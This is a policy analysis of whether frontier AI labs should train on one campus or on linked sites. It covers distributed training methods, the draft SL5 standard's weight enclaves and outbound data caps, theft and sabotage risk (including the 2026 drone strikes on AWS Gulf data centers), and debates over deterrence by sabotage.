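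NVIDIA's engineers first trained a 340-billion-weight model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then trained it with the same number of GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The linked run kept more than 96 percent of the single-site speed because the engineers combined gradients within each site first, so that less data had to cross the long link, and sent the data in chunks while the chips were still computing. Because the sites synchronized at every step, the test mainly had to show that training stayed fast. But it used only a tiny fraction of the number of chips in Colossus 2.

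Microsoft has announced the most ambitious network. *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, a Data Center Frontier trade article written partly with AI tools, reports that a dedicated fiber network joins the Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft reported that it had laid about 120,000 miles of new fiber in the United States within a year. Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud and AI group, said in 2025 that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. A single link with all of that capacity could send the gradient of a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth in about 80 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for a training step of a few seconds.

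It is unclear whether Microsoft uses the network to pretrain a single model across campuses. Data Center Frontier writes that pretraining usually stays on one site, while reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data production go wherever there is room. The network would then let two campuses work on the same model without sharing pretraining, which requires the most communication. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had earlier interpreted the evidence differently. Transformer quotes him as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, and that Microsoft's and OpenAI's actions suggested they had worked out how to train across data centers.

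None of these cases is a confirmed frontier run across campuses hundreds of kilometers apart. Labs publish few details of their training, so such a run may well have happened unannounced.

### What linking costs in engineering

A synchronized run can't begin its next step until every group of chips has finished, so one broken chip or slow site holds up all the rest. Failures become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Linking sites adds long fiber lines and more switches, which can also break.

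Decoupled training reduces the damage from each failure. Douillard and colleagues simulated the share of time that chips would spend on useful training steps if each chip failed once a year.

| Simulated chips | One synchronized group that stops for failures | One synchronized group that can drop failed chips | Eight decoupled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% |
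| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

In his announcement, Douillard compared the 88 percent for 1.2 million chips with the 27 percent, but the middle column is the fairer comparison, because Google already has software that can drop failed chips. The failure rate in the table is also high. Meta reported one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours when it trained Llama 3.1, or one every 5.7 years for each GPU. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as the clusters in the first two rows, where decoupling gains 10 to 16 percentage points. A lab could also get this gain on a single campus by dividing its chips into decoupled groups.

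Scheduling gets harder too, because different sites tend to have different chips. When the team mixed two generations of Google chips, the slowest group lagged the fastest by 18 percent, and the engineers deliberately added further speed differences. If the system waited for all eight groups at each exchange, the chips did useful work only 84 percent of the time. If it never waited, the chips stayed busy but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving the chips idle. So the method can handle uneven sites, but only with careful tuning, and these tests used models of 2 billion weights.

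Labs regularly save the full state of a run, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a breakdown. If each site trains and saves on its own schedule, the saved pieces may not fit together, and in the worst case engineers would have to restart the run from the beginning. Decoupled DiLoCo needs a procedure to coordinate its checkpoints. The order of updates also depends on which group is ready first, so two runs with the same data can produce different models. To repeat a run exactly, for example to trace a fault, engineers need a log of every exchange and failure.

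A developer building at many sites has to deal with separate permits, regulators and shortages of skilled workers at each one, and the fiber connecting them may have to cross several states. Epoch AI considers permitting a bigger obstacle than the cost of the fiber.

How much linking sites would slow a full-size frontier run remains uncertain. Transformer inferred from the rush to build giant campuses that the slowdown must be substantial. NVIDIA's test and Epoch AI's calculation both suggest a slowdown of 5 percent or less for sites with fast private links, and companies may instead build giant campuses mainly because they are simpler to run.

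A lab that spreads out also bets that future training methods will work across linked sites. Any method that works across linked sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true. The current shift toward reinforcement learning and synthetic data favors linked sites, but Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, warned in a 2025 comment to the publication Transformer that reinforcement learning was still poorly understood. If the next advance needed constant, heavy traffic between all the chips in a run, a lab with ten medium-sized sites could use it only at the scale of its largest site.

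## What does a single perimeter protect that linked sites do not?

A lab that trains on a single campus never has to send gradients off site, so it can tightly limit how much data leaves through any exit. The most detailed published case for doing so is the first draft of the SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026.

### Weight enclaves and the outbound cap

The draft divides a lab's isolated network into two zones. Weight enclaves contain the model and every system that has to read its weights, including the systems that train it, run it or study its inner workings. The outer zone contains everything else, such as researchers' computers and the machines where AI models run experiments. Researchers can try new code in the outer zone. Inside an enclave, only code that the lab has tested and digitally signed may run, and nobody may write code interactively.

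Each enclave must be in a single facility, and a lab with several enclaves may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at the edge of each enclave must also limit how fast data can leave (the outbound cap). Anything too big for the cap has to travel on encrypted storage devices. The outer zone can still span several sites, so a lab could keep its weights on a campus in Indiana while its researchers worked in San Francisco.

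In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They do provide for encrypted enclave traffic between buildings, so one enclave could presumably cover several buildings on one property. It would have to cover most of a campus to hold a whole frontier training run.

Unlike most defenses against theft, the cap on outgoing data works even if no one notices the thief, because the model is very large and can leave only slowly. The 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's linked-site design takes up 144 terabytes, or about 1.15 petabits. For copying to take a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the lab has to set the cap at about 37 megabits per second. That is slower than many home internet connections, which Epoch AI says can typically upload at up to about 60 megabits per second.

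A cap this low still leaves room for useful work. Plain text takes roughly 4 bytes per token, so 37 megabits per second is enough for more than a million tokens per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use even less bandwidth. The lab could send only the model's answers, without its reasoning, or combine results inside the enclave before sending them. It could also send only the outline of an experiment and let a less capable model in the outer zone work out the details.

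The bandwidth cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that researchers need, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab needs other controls if it is not. For a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion weights, a cap of about 1 megabit per second, or some 30,000 tokens of text per second, would make copying the weights take a year. A thief who settled for a rougher copy, with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, could finish in three months. The draft does not set a threshold and leaves each lab to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

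The same difference in size makes it easier to protect a site that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design for such sites that uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. It concludes that labs could build these sites today with proven technology if they accept fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access. Fixed software would be hard to accept in training, where engineers often change the code.

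Nobody has shown that a single training campus can reach Security Level 5 (SL5), which means withstanding the top operations of the most capable states. In his 2025 policy essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such operations. He expected full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, and recommended starting with small pilot sites that would run models but not pretrain them.

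### Why the cap rules out linked-site training

Each link in Epoch AI's design carries 6 petabits per second, about 160 million times as much as a 37-megabit cap would allow.

A smaller model would not remove the conflict. The gradient is about as large as the weights, so if the cap makes copying the weights take a year, sending one full gradient also takes about a year. Halving the model's size would halve the gradient, but the lab would also have to halve the cap to get the same protection. The table shows how often sites could exchange full gradients at different caps during a 100-day run of the 144-terabyte model.

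| Time needed to copy the model | Cap | Full exchanges possible in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 megabits per second | None |
| 30 days | 440 megabits per second | 3 |
| 1 day | 13 gigabits per second | 100 |
| 1 hour | 320 gigabits per second | 2,400 |
| 0.2 seconds | 6 petabits per second | More than 1.8 million, the number Epoch AI's run needs |

Synchronizing less often reduces the traffic, but not enough to meet the cap. The longest interval Charles and colleagues tested was 300 steps, which would take 24 minutes in Epoch AI's run. Sending 144 terabytes every 24 minutes requires about 800 gigabits per second, or 22,000 times the cap. Even if engineers also compressed each exchange a hundredfold, the traffic would still be about 220 times the cap.

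If a lab exempted only a fast line to its own second campus from the cap, it would lose the cap's protection against an intruder who controls machines inside the enclave. The security of the weights would then depend on the line and the second campus. The lab also could not rely on unusual traffic volumes to reveal a theft. With an exchange every 4.8 seconds, the sites would send each other 18,000 full gradients a day, and one copy of the weights would increase that traffic by less than a hundredth of a percent.

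Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make training across distant sites infeasible. The only way they suggest to keep it, which they call speculative, is to exchange updates on storage devices. Under the current draft, a lab that wants SL5 protection therefore has to do all of a run's pretraining on one campus, although it can spread much of its other work over several.

### How the draft protects links between sites

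The draft also requires the lab to install at least two encryptors in series, made by different companies, at each connection between the outer zone's sites. An encryptor is a device at the edge of a site that scrambles outgoing traffic and unscrambles incoming traffic. With two in a row, the traffic stays unreadable even if one of them has a flaw. This principle is called the Rule of Two and comes from the US National Security Agency.

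Both devices must be certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government standard for encryption hardware that includes protection against tampering. Government agencies and their contractors can get encryptors that meet a higher NSA standard, Type 1. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable if the government is willing to help. They leave open whether Level 3 is good enough against the most capable states.

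The draft also requires protected cabling, meaning hardened conduit and lines with alarms, for any traffic that leaves a weight enclave's shielded area, even if the traffic is encrypted. The US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence require such cabling only for unencrypted traffic. The draft's overview lists protected cabling for nearby connections, and it would be hard to use over long distances. An alarm helps only if guards can reach the line quickly, and guards from either campus would be hours away from the midpoint of the 700 miles between Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses.

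Thiergart and colleagues' ban on networking enclaves is provisional. They ask readers for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance lines can withstand attacks by a state, and say that such evidence could change their requirements. If the lines proved safe, the strongest published objection to linked-site training would be much weaker.

### Is strong encryption enough?

One argument that encryption is enough is that governments routinely send classified material over lines they do not control. The Rule of Two comes from an NSA program that lets agencies protect classified data with layers of commercial products. If a state has a 10 percent chance of breaking each of two layers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 1 percent chance of breaking both.

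Gradients are also much harder to use than weights, because a thief would need the starting weights and nearly every update since to reconstruct the model. In Epoch AI's design, that would be about 1.8 million updates of 144 terabytes each, or 260 million terabytes. But this protection depends on the training method. Decoupled DiLoCo sends the weights themselves, so a thief could collect a full set in 24 steps.

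A single campus is also vulnerable, because chips have to hold data unencrypted while they compute, wherever they are. An intruder who can read their memory doesn't need to tap the long-distance line between sites. If the chips are much easier to break into than the two good encryptors at its ends, the line adds little to the total risk.

Encryption protects data traveling between sites but not the machines at either end, and a second site adds a second set of machines that can read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt data only inside themselves, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the server still cannot read it. Current chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory private, and commercial makers do not design this kind of protection to withstand physical attacks.

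*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also casts doubt on these protections, known as confidential computing. It notes that they were not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries, and recommends developing a sealed device that would store the weights and perform all computation on them internally. Such a device would make linked sites safer, but it would protect a single campus too.

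Anyone who has the encryption keys can read the traffic without breaking the encryption. Buying the two encryptors from different companies does not help much if the same few employees manage the keys for both. A state could also store encrypted traffic now and read it years later if it obtains the keys or a way to break the encryption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that any lab that wants to protect its research ideas from leading state-sponsored groups use encryption that can withstand future quantum computers.

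The equipment may also be insecure when it arrives. Nevo's list of threats includes encryption flaws, deliberate backdoors in algorithms or products, and compromised suppliers. The Rule of Two is meant to protect against a bad supplier, but two manufacturers may use the same component or software, and a flaw in it could defeat both layers. The 1 percent chance in the earlier example would then be closer to 10 percent.

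Linked training also needs a lot of encryption equipment. Each link in Epoch AI's design is made up of 800-gigabit-per-second channels, so 6 petabits per second takes 7,500 of them. If one encryptor could handle one channel, two layers of encryption would take 15,000 encryptors at each end of every link. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the network leaves out these encryptors. The lab would have to inspect them all, and some would fail during the run. A secure encryptor blocks traffic when it fails, which could make every site wait. The draft lists backup arrangements for such failures as an open question.

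Two certified encryptors in series would almost certainly protect the link between campuses from a criminal group. Public evidence is not enough to tell whether they would withstand a top-priority state operation, because the governments that know what such operations can do keep it secret. Encryption probably makes the link a poor target, and the stronger objection to linked sites is that the second campus has its own chips, keys and staff to attack.

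### What each extra site adds

Some security work is the same whether a site holds a thousand chips or a million. Under the draft, each site needs its own shielded area, with solid walls, floor and ceiling, and interlocking double doors at every entrance. Guards must be able to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

At least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at each site at all times, and someone with that clearance must escort every visitor and outside technician. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees. Five sites would need 42 people for this task alone, and the 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would need nearly 200.

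These people are hard to find and to vet. Thiergart and colleagues want the lab to interview them and their references before clearing them, monitor them closely and rescreen them every 13 months. They concede that a private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government. More locations also mean more legal systems. The draft notes that laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a lab can monitor its staff, and does not settle how to screen non-US citizens and staff at foreign offices. The cross-border network that RAND researchers proposed for Europe would face this problem in every country.

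Each site also needs its own builders, electricians and cooling technicians, many of whom will be local contractors, and its own deliveries of encryptors, switches and power equipment. Any of these could give an attacker a way in.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, which attracts both capable states and sophisticated insiders. If a lab splits a training run across sites using data parallelism, every site has a complete copy of the weights, so a thief needs to break into only one of them. If the lab divided the model by layers instead, a thief at one site would get only part of it.

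If each of *n* sites has the same chance *p* of a breach, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses a 5 percent chance per site over the length of a run, but only as an illustration, since nobody has a reliable figure.

| Number of sites | Chance that at least one is breached | Chance per site that would keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
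| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 23 | 69% | 0.2% |

A lab with five sites would have to make each one about five times as secure as a single campus to have the same overall risk.

The sites' chances of a breach are not independent, because sites in the same run use the same chips, software and encryptors, and often the same administrators, so one flaw could expose them all. Suppose that 3 percentage points of each site's 5 percent chance came from shared weaknesses and 2 from weaknesses specific to that site. The chance of at least one breach among five sites would then be about 12 percent, compared with 23 percent if the chances were independent. If every weakness were shared, it would be 5 percent, the same as for one site.

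Attackers will also look for the weakest site, perhaps the newest or the one with the least experienced staff. If one of the five sites had a 15 percent chance of a breach and the others 5 percent, the chance of at least one breach would rise to 31 percent. But an attacker with a fixed budget would have to divide it to try all five sites, which might lower the chance at each. The lab would also have to divide its security budget among them.

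The table also assumes that a large campus is no easier to breach than a small one. But a 5 GW campus needs more technicians than a 1 GW campus, which gives an attacker more people to bribe or threaten. If all the risk came from individual employees, and the number of employees depended only on the number of chips, one large campus would be as exposed as five small ones with the same total number of chips. The argument for a single campus therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from what each site adds, such as entrances, links, local contractors and managers. That share seems likely to be substantial, but no published study has measured it.

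### What gets past a single perimeter

A fence around one campus does not stop the people who are allowed inside. The draft tries to limit what any one of them can do by requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one of the few custodians the lab has cleared. Two people working together could still get around that rule. The cap also does not apply to a storage device that someone carries out of the building. A single campus may reduce the number of people with this kind of access, but a gigawatt site still needs a large staff.

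Some insiders work off campus. In the draft's design, researchers in a remote office can write code and send it to the enclave after testing. If one of them is working for an attacker, the lab has to rely on its tests and reviews to catch malicious code, no matter how far the office is from the chips.

A single perimeter does not keep out hardware that was compromised before delivery, and a lab with one campus buys from the same few manufacturers as a lab with five. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. They want labs to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, but a sample could easily miss a few altered ones among hundreds of thousands. The outbound cap would make it very hard for an altered chip to send out the weights, so a single enclave would still protect against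 theft. It would not prevent the chip from corrupting the training run.

Research ideas are harder to keep inside a perimeter than weights, because a lab can't gather them on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods have halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts it to roughly a third each year. A rival who steals these methods could therefore save years of work. Participants in the study's 2025 workshop pointed out that some of the most important ideas are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on outbound data would not prevent such leaks.

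The study identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain such ideas. Experts rated several as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because they exploit mistakes by the lab and its staff. The workshop participants consistently ranked espionage through people, including employees who give away secrets by accident, as their top concern.

Protecting ideas at the highest level would change how researchers live. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated facilities, on-site housing, travel restrictions, a ban on remote work, and a rule that nobody works on more than one of the most sensitive subjects. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of such security would outweigh the drawbacks. Most of those from intelligence agencies considered advanced physical measures essential, while several from traditional cybersecurity doubted their value.

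A lab that accepted these restrictions could house its researchers beside its chips and guard both together, but the restrictions would protect its ideas just as well if the researchers lived on one secure site and the chips were on five others. Protecting the weights also protects some of the ideas, because anyone who has a model can work out some of the methods used to build it.

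## How much more exposed is a single campus to sabotage and physical attack?

A fence and a cap on outbound data make it hard to steal a model from a campus, but they do little against an attacker who only wants to stop the lab's training. That attacker might prefer the lab to use a single campus, because one successful attack could halt all its training. There was very little evidence of how long a large data center takes to recover from an attack until 2026, when Iran's war with the United States and Israel provided some.

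### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the US and Israel launched their first strikes, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, this was the first use of military force against public cloud infrastructure.

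AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The company had planned for local disasters. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that AWS divides each of its 39 regions into at least three zones, so that if one fails, the others should take over. The zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that data can move between them quickly. In the UAE, the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once, which defeated the usual recovery plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

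Recovery has been slow. In April, the disruption spread to a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole region offline. On April 30, Amazon said it expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September, more than 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored only five in each place, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

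On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup design could withstand. By late October, almost eight months after the strikes, AWS had given no date for restoring full service in either country.

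The war caused some of this delay. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, reports that further strikes interrupted repairs, and that heavy equipment arrived late and cost more because the Strait of Hormuz was closed. A site in a country at peace should recover faster.

### How customers with capacity elsewhere fared

AWS says most customers resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Centrum.cz, a weak source, reports that Careem, a Middle Eastern ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced full service the next day. Some customers lost data permanently because they kept their only copy in an affected zone.

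Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article, that a Russian strike on September 23 destroyed the Kyiv data center of the Ukrainian web-hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had already reserved enough computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

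These companies needed only ordinary servers. The Russian technology company Yandex is a closer parallel to an AI lab because it lost the use of more specialized machines. According to Mint's *Decoded*, Ukrainian drones in October struck three Yandex data centers that housed three supercomputers with NVIDIA A100 chips. Export restrictions make such chips hard for Russia to replace. It is not yet clear how much the strikes will set back Russian AI.

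### What carries over to a campus in the United States

The Gulf sites are within 200 miles of Iran, while a campus in Indiana or Texas is thousands of miles from China or Russia, the states most capable of attacking it. An open strike on it would also be an act of war against a nuclear power, whereas Iran was already at war with the United States and hit targets in smaller neighboring countries. In peacetime, a rival that wanted to stop an American lab would be much more likely to use covert sabotage. The guards, screening and escorts that protect a campus against theft would also help against sabotage.

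Those measures would do little in a war. AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at data centers are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop missiles. The buildings are also too large to hide. According to Stokel-Walker, aviation law generally bars companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, so a lab could not simply buy its own air defenses and would have to persuade the government to defend the campus.

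Capacity elsewhere would also matter more to a lab than it did to AWS's customers. A bank that leaves the UAE needs a tiny share of another cloud region, but a lab that loses a gigawatt campus is unlikely to find another gigawatt that nobody is using. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. Hindustan Times gives the cost of AI data centers as at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, which is about twice the cost per gigawatt in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for a 10 GW run.

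The UAE may split up a 5 GW AI campus that it had planned to build on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. According to four people familiar with the plans, cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the project will now probably become a network of data centers around the country, with air defenses and some underground buildings. The revised plan is not final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned. The first gigawatt is still due to be built on the original site, with some added protection.

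Most companies have stayed in the Gulf. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects there has continued without broad stoppages, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), although insurance costs have risen sharply. Iran has published a list of 18 companies it considers possible targets, including large US technology firms, and renewed its threats in October.

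### The Gladstone claim

The best-known claim about peacetime sabotage comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. The firm's founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, wrote that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. They spent a year on the research and visited a large US technology company's data center with former US special forces personnel. They also said they had heard of an attempted attack on a similar data center that would have shut it down for months if it had worked.

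Outsiders cannot check any of this. The authors removed the details of the attack from the public version, which was reasonable because publishing them could help an attacker. TIME, which reported the claim, also saw only a redacted copy. The authors say the full version circulated inside the White House, but no official has publicly confirmed the finding.

The length of the outage is believable because AWS's sites have been out for longer than six months, although they suffered repeated military strikes in a war zone. The cost of the attack is doubtful because it depends entirely on the missing details.

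The claim also concerns a much smaller site than today's largest campuses. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion pays for about 40 MW. If the $2 billion covers the buildings but not the chips, Epoch AI's construction costs suggest about 220 MW. Colossus 2 is many times larger than either. It is unclear from the published claim whether an attack that stops a 40 MW site would stop all of a campus as large as Colossus 2 or only part of it.

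### Why recovery takes so long

Before a damaged data center can restart, inspectors have to declare the buildings safe, builders have to repair them, and technicians have to dry out, replace and test the equipment. Much of this work can't overlap, so one late delivery can hold up the rest.

The equipment that supplies power and cooling often takes longest to replace. Large transformers, which convert high-voltage grid electricity to a voltage the site can use, are usually built to order. Generators and large cooling units also come from a small number of factories, which the AI boom has filled with orders. Gladstone reports that many of these parts are on back order for several years. A lab that lost its campus would have to wait for them alongside companies building new campuses.

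Politics could make the wait longer. The authors say that many critical parts come mostly or only from China. They expect China to delay deliveries if it believes the United States is close to a decisive advance in AI, and they warn that lead times could "lengthen mysteriously". This is a prediction, but such delays would be easy to impose and hard to prove deliberate.

A lab can shorten the wait by keeping spare transformers, generators and cooling units in storage somewhere else. Spares are expensive and usually sit idle, but they cost little compared with a campus worth $50 billion. A company with several sites could share one set of spares among them if the sites used the same equipment. If it was also building new sites, it could divert equipment meant for them to the damaged one, which a lab with a single finished campus could not do.

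Even after a successful repair, the lab would be behind its competitors. The computing capacity of the largest single site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab lost the world's largest campus for a year and then got it back unchanged, it would have less than a third of the capacity of the new largest site. After a seven-month outage, it would have about half.

### What spreading out does to the risk

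Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of being lost during a training run, an illustrative figure because nobody knows the real one. Lab A has one campus, while Lab B has the same number of chips split equally among five sites with independent risks.

Lab A and Lab B both lose 10 percent of their capacity on average. Lab A has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Each of Lab B's five sites has the same 10 percent chance of being lost, but losing one removes only a fifth of the lab's chips.

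| Share of capacity lost | Lab A (one campus) | Lab B (five sites) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% |
| One fifth | Not possible | 33% |
| Two fifths | Not possible | 7.3% |
| Three fifths | Not possible | 0.8% |
| Four fifths | Not possible | 0.05% |
| Everything | 10% | 0.001% |

The chance that Lab B loses all five sites is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, about four times Lab A's risk of any loss. The chance of a theft from at least one site follows the same formula, but a thief who gets into one site has the whole model, while a saboteur who destroys one site destroys only a fifth of the chips.

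Whether Lab B is better off depends on how bad a total loss would be. If a lab that lost everything would only finish its model late, the two labs face similar risks. If the lab would fall behind for good, as Thiergart argues could happen once AI systems do most AI research, even a small chance of losing everything matters more than frequent small losses.

This comparison covers only sabotage that openly stops work. If an attacker covertly corrupts data or software at one site, synchronization spreads the effect to the weights at all five within seconds. Extra sites don't protect the lab against this kind of sabotage, and they give the attacker more ways in.

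### Causes that hit several sites together

The one-in-100,000 figure is far too low because real sites share causes of failure. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each site's 10 percent risk come from an event that disables all five sites at once, such as a war or a flaw in equipment they all use. Lab B's chance of losing everything is then about 2 percent, which is 2,000 times the earlier figure but still a fifth of Lab A's risk.

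AWS's zones in the UAE, for example, were far enough apart that an accident at one should have spared the others, but all were within range of the same attacker. Linked training sites can be much further apart. Distance adds so little to synchronization time that a lab loses almost no speed by putting them in different parts of a continent. Google's neighboring campuses in Iowa and Nebraska would share a tornado season, a regional grid and, in a war, much of the same danger.

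Distance between sites does not help if they share a supplier, operator or software. If five campuses buy transformers from one factory, a delay there holds up all five. If one company runs them all, a dishonest employee with access to its central control system could disrupt every site. A software update with a hidden fault would reach them all on the same day. A lab could reduce these risks by using different suppliers at different sites, but it would then need more kinds of spare parts and more specialized staff.

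Linking the sites also creates a new shared point of failure, because a training run that depends on one private fiber network stops if that network fails. The damage would be much smaller than losing the campuses, since the chips would survive and each site could train alone or do other work.

### Can one campus make up for the risk?

A lab with one campus can spend its whole defense budget there, and a government can protect one site more easily than five. If heavier defenses cut Lab A's risk from 10 percent to 5, it would lose half as much capacity on average as Lab B, whose sites would each still face a 10 percent risk. Lab A would have to cut its risk to 2 percent to match Lab B's chance of losing all its capacity.

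Guards and a deep perimeter may be able to protect a single campus from saboteurs on foot. Defending it against an air attack is much harder. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced buildings, underground construction and air defenses among the available measures, but warns that they are expensive and may not hold up against sustained attack. Although the paper is about overseas sites, where the threat is greater, concrete and air defenses have the same limits in Texas.

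A large campus could also limit its losses if its buildings stood well apart and had separate power and cooling, since an attack might then stop only some of them. Both AWS sites in the UAE lost service after hits on individual buildings, but neither was designed on the scale of a modern AI campus. Separate systems cost more, and an attacker willing to use enough force could still hit every building.

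A second reply is that the lab can keep copies of its model elsewhere. A lab that sent a checkpoint to a distant vault every week, on encrypted storage devices as the draft SL5 standard allows, would lose at most a week of training progress if its campus were destroyed. But the chips would still be gone, so the lab would have nowhere to finish training the model. AWS's customers could resume within days because Amazon had room for them in other regions.

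The copies also create a new target for thieves. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint lets a lab recover a long run but is also a portable copy of the model. A lab that stores 14 weekly checkpoints from a 100-day run in one vault has to guard the vault almost as well as the campus. It could reduce the danger by keeping only the latest copy and storing the decryption key in a third location. A lab that links its sites and uses data parallelism gets the same backup without extra effort, because each site already has a full copy of the weights.

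Those who favor one campus can also point out that linked sites may not keep working when one fails. In an ordinary synchronous run, the loss of one site stops the other four. If the software can remove the missing site and divide its share of each batch among the rest, the run resumes at four fifths of its former speed. Decoupled training does this automatically. If the lab divided the model by layers and the surviving sites have no room for the missing site's layers, they have to wait.

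The difference is large. Suppose each site has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, every loss happens halfway through a 100-day run, and a lost site takes 210 days to repair, a little less than AWS's outage so far. The average delays are then as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance of an interruption | Most likely delay if one occurs | Average delay, counting runs with no interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
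| One campus | 10% | 210 days | 21 days |
| Five sites, all needed | 41% | 210 days | 86 days |
| Five sites, any can drop out | 41% | 12.5 days | 7 days |

The 12.5 days is the extra time four sites need to do 50 days of work meant for five. Compared with a lab that has a single campus, a lab that links its sites but cannot continue without one of them is about four times worse off, while a lab that has prepared to lose a site is three times better off. Spreading out therefore protects a run only if the lab has designed and tested its training software to survive the loss of a site. Otherwise, it protects only the chips at the other sites, which the lab could still use for a smaller run.

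### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to deliberately threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state with a decisive lead in AI could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of its AI could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before either happened, covertly if possible and by openly attacking data centers if necessary. Because each state knows this, they argue, none can safely race for a monopoly.

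The authors argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals verify what the data centers are doing. An attack on a remote data center would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

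Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotaging a rival's training run would be a preventive attack on a project that had not yet harmed anyone, and the victim might well strike back.

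Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would also struggle to see how close their rivals were to superintelligence. They can count a rival's data centers in satellite images, but the images don't show better training methods. A state that misread the signs could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. These objections are serious because a threat deters only if both sides know what would trigger it.

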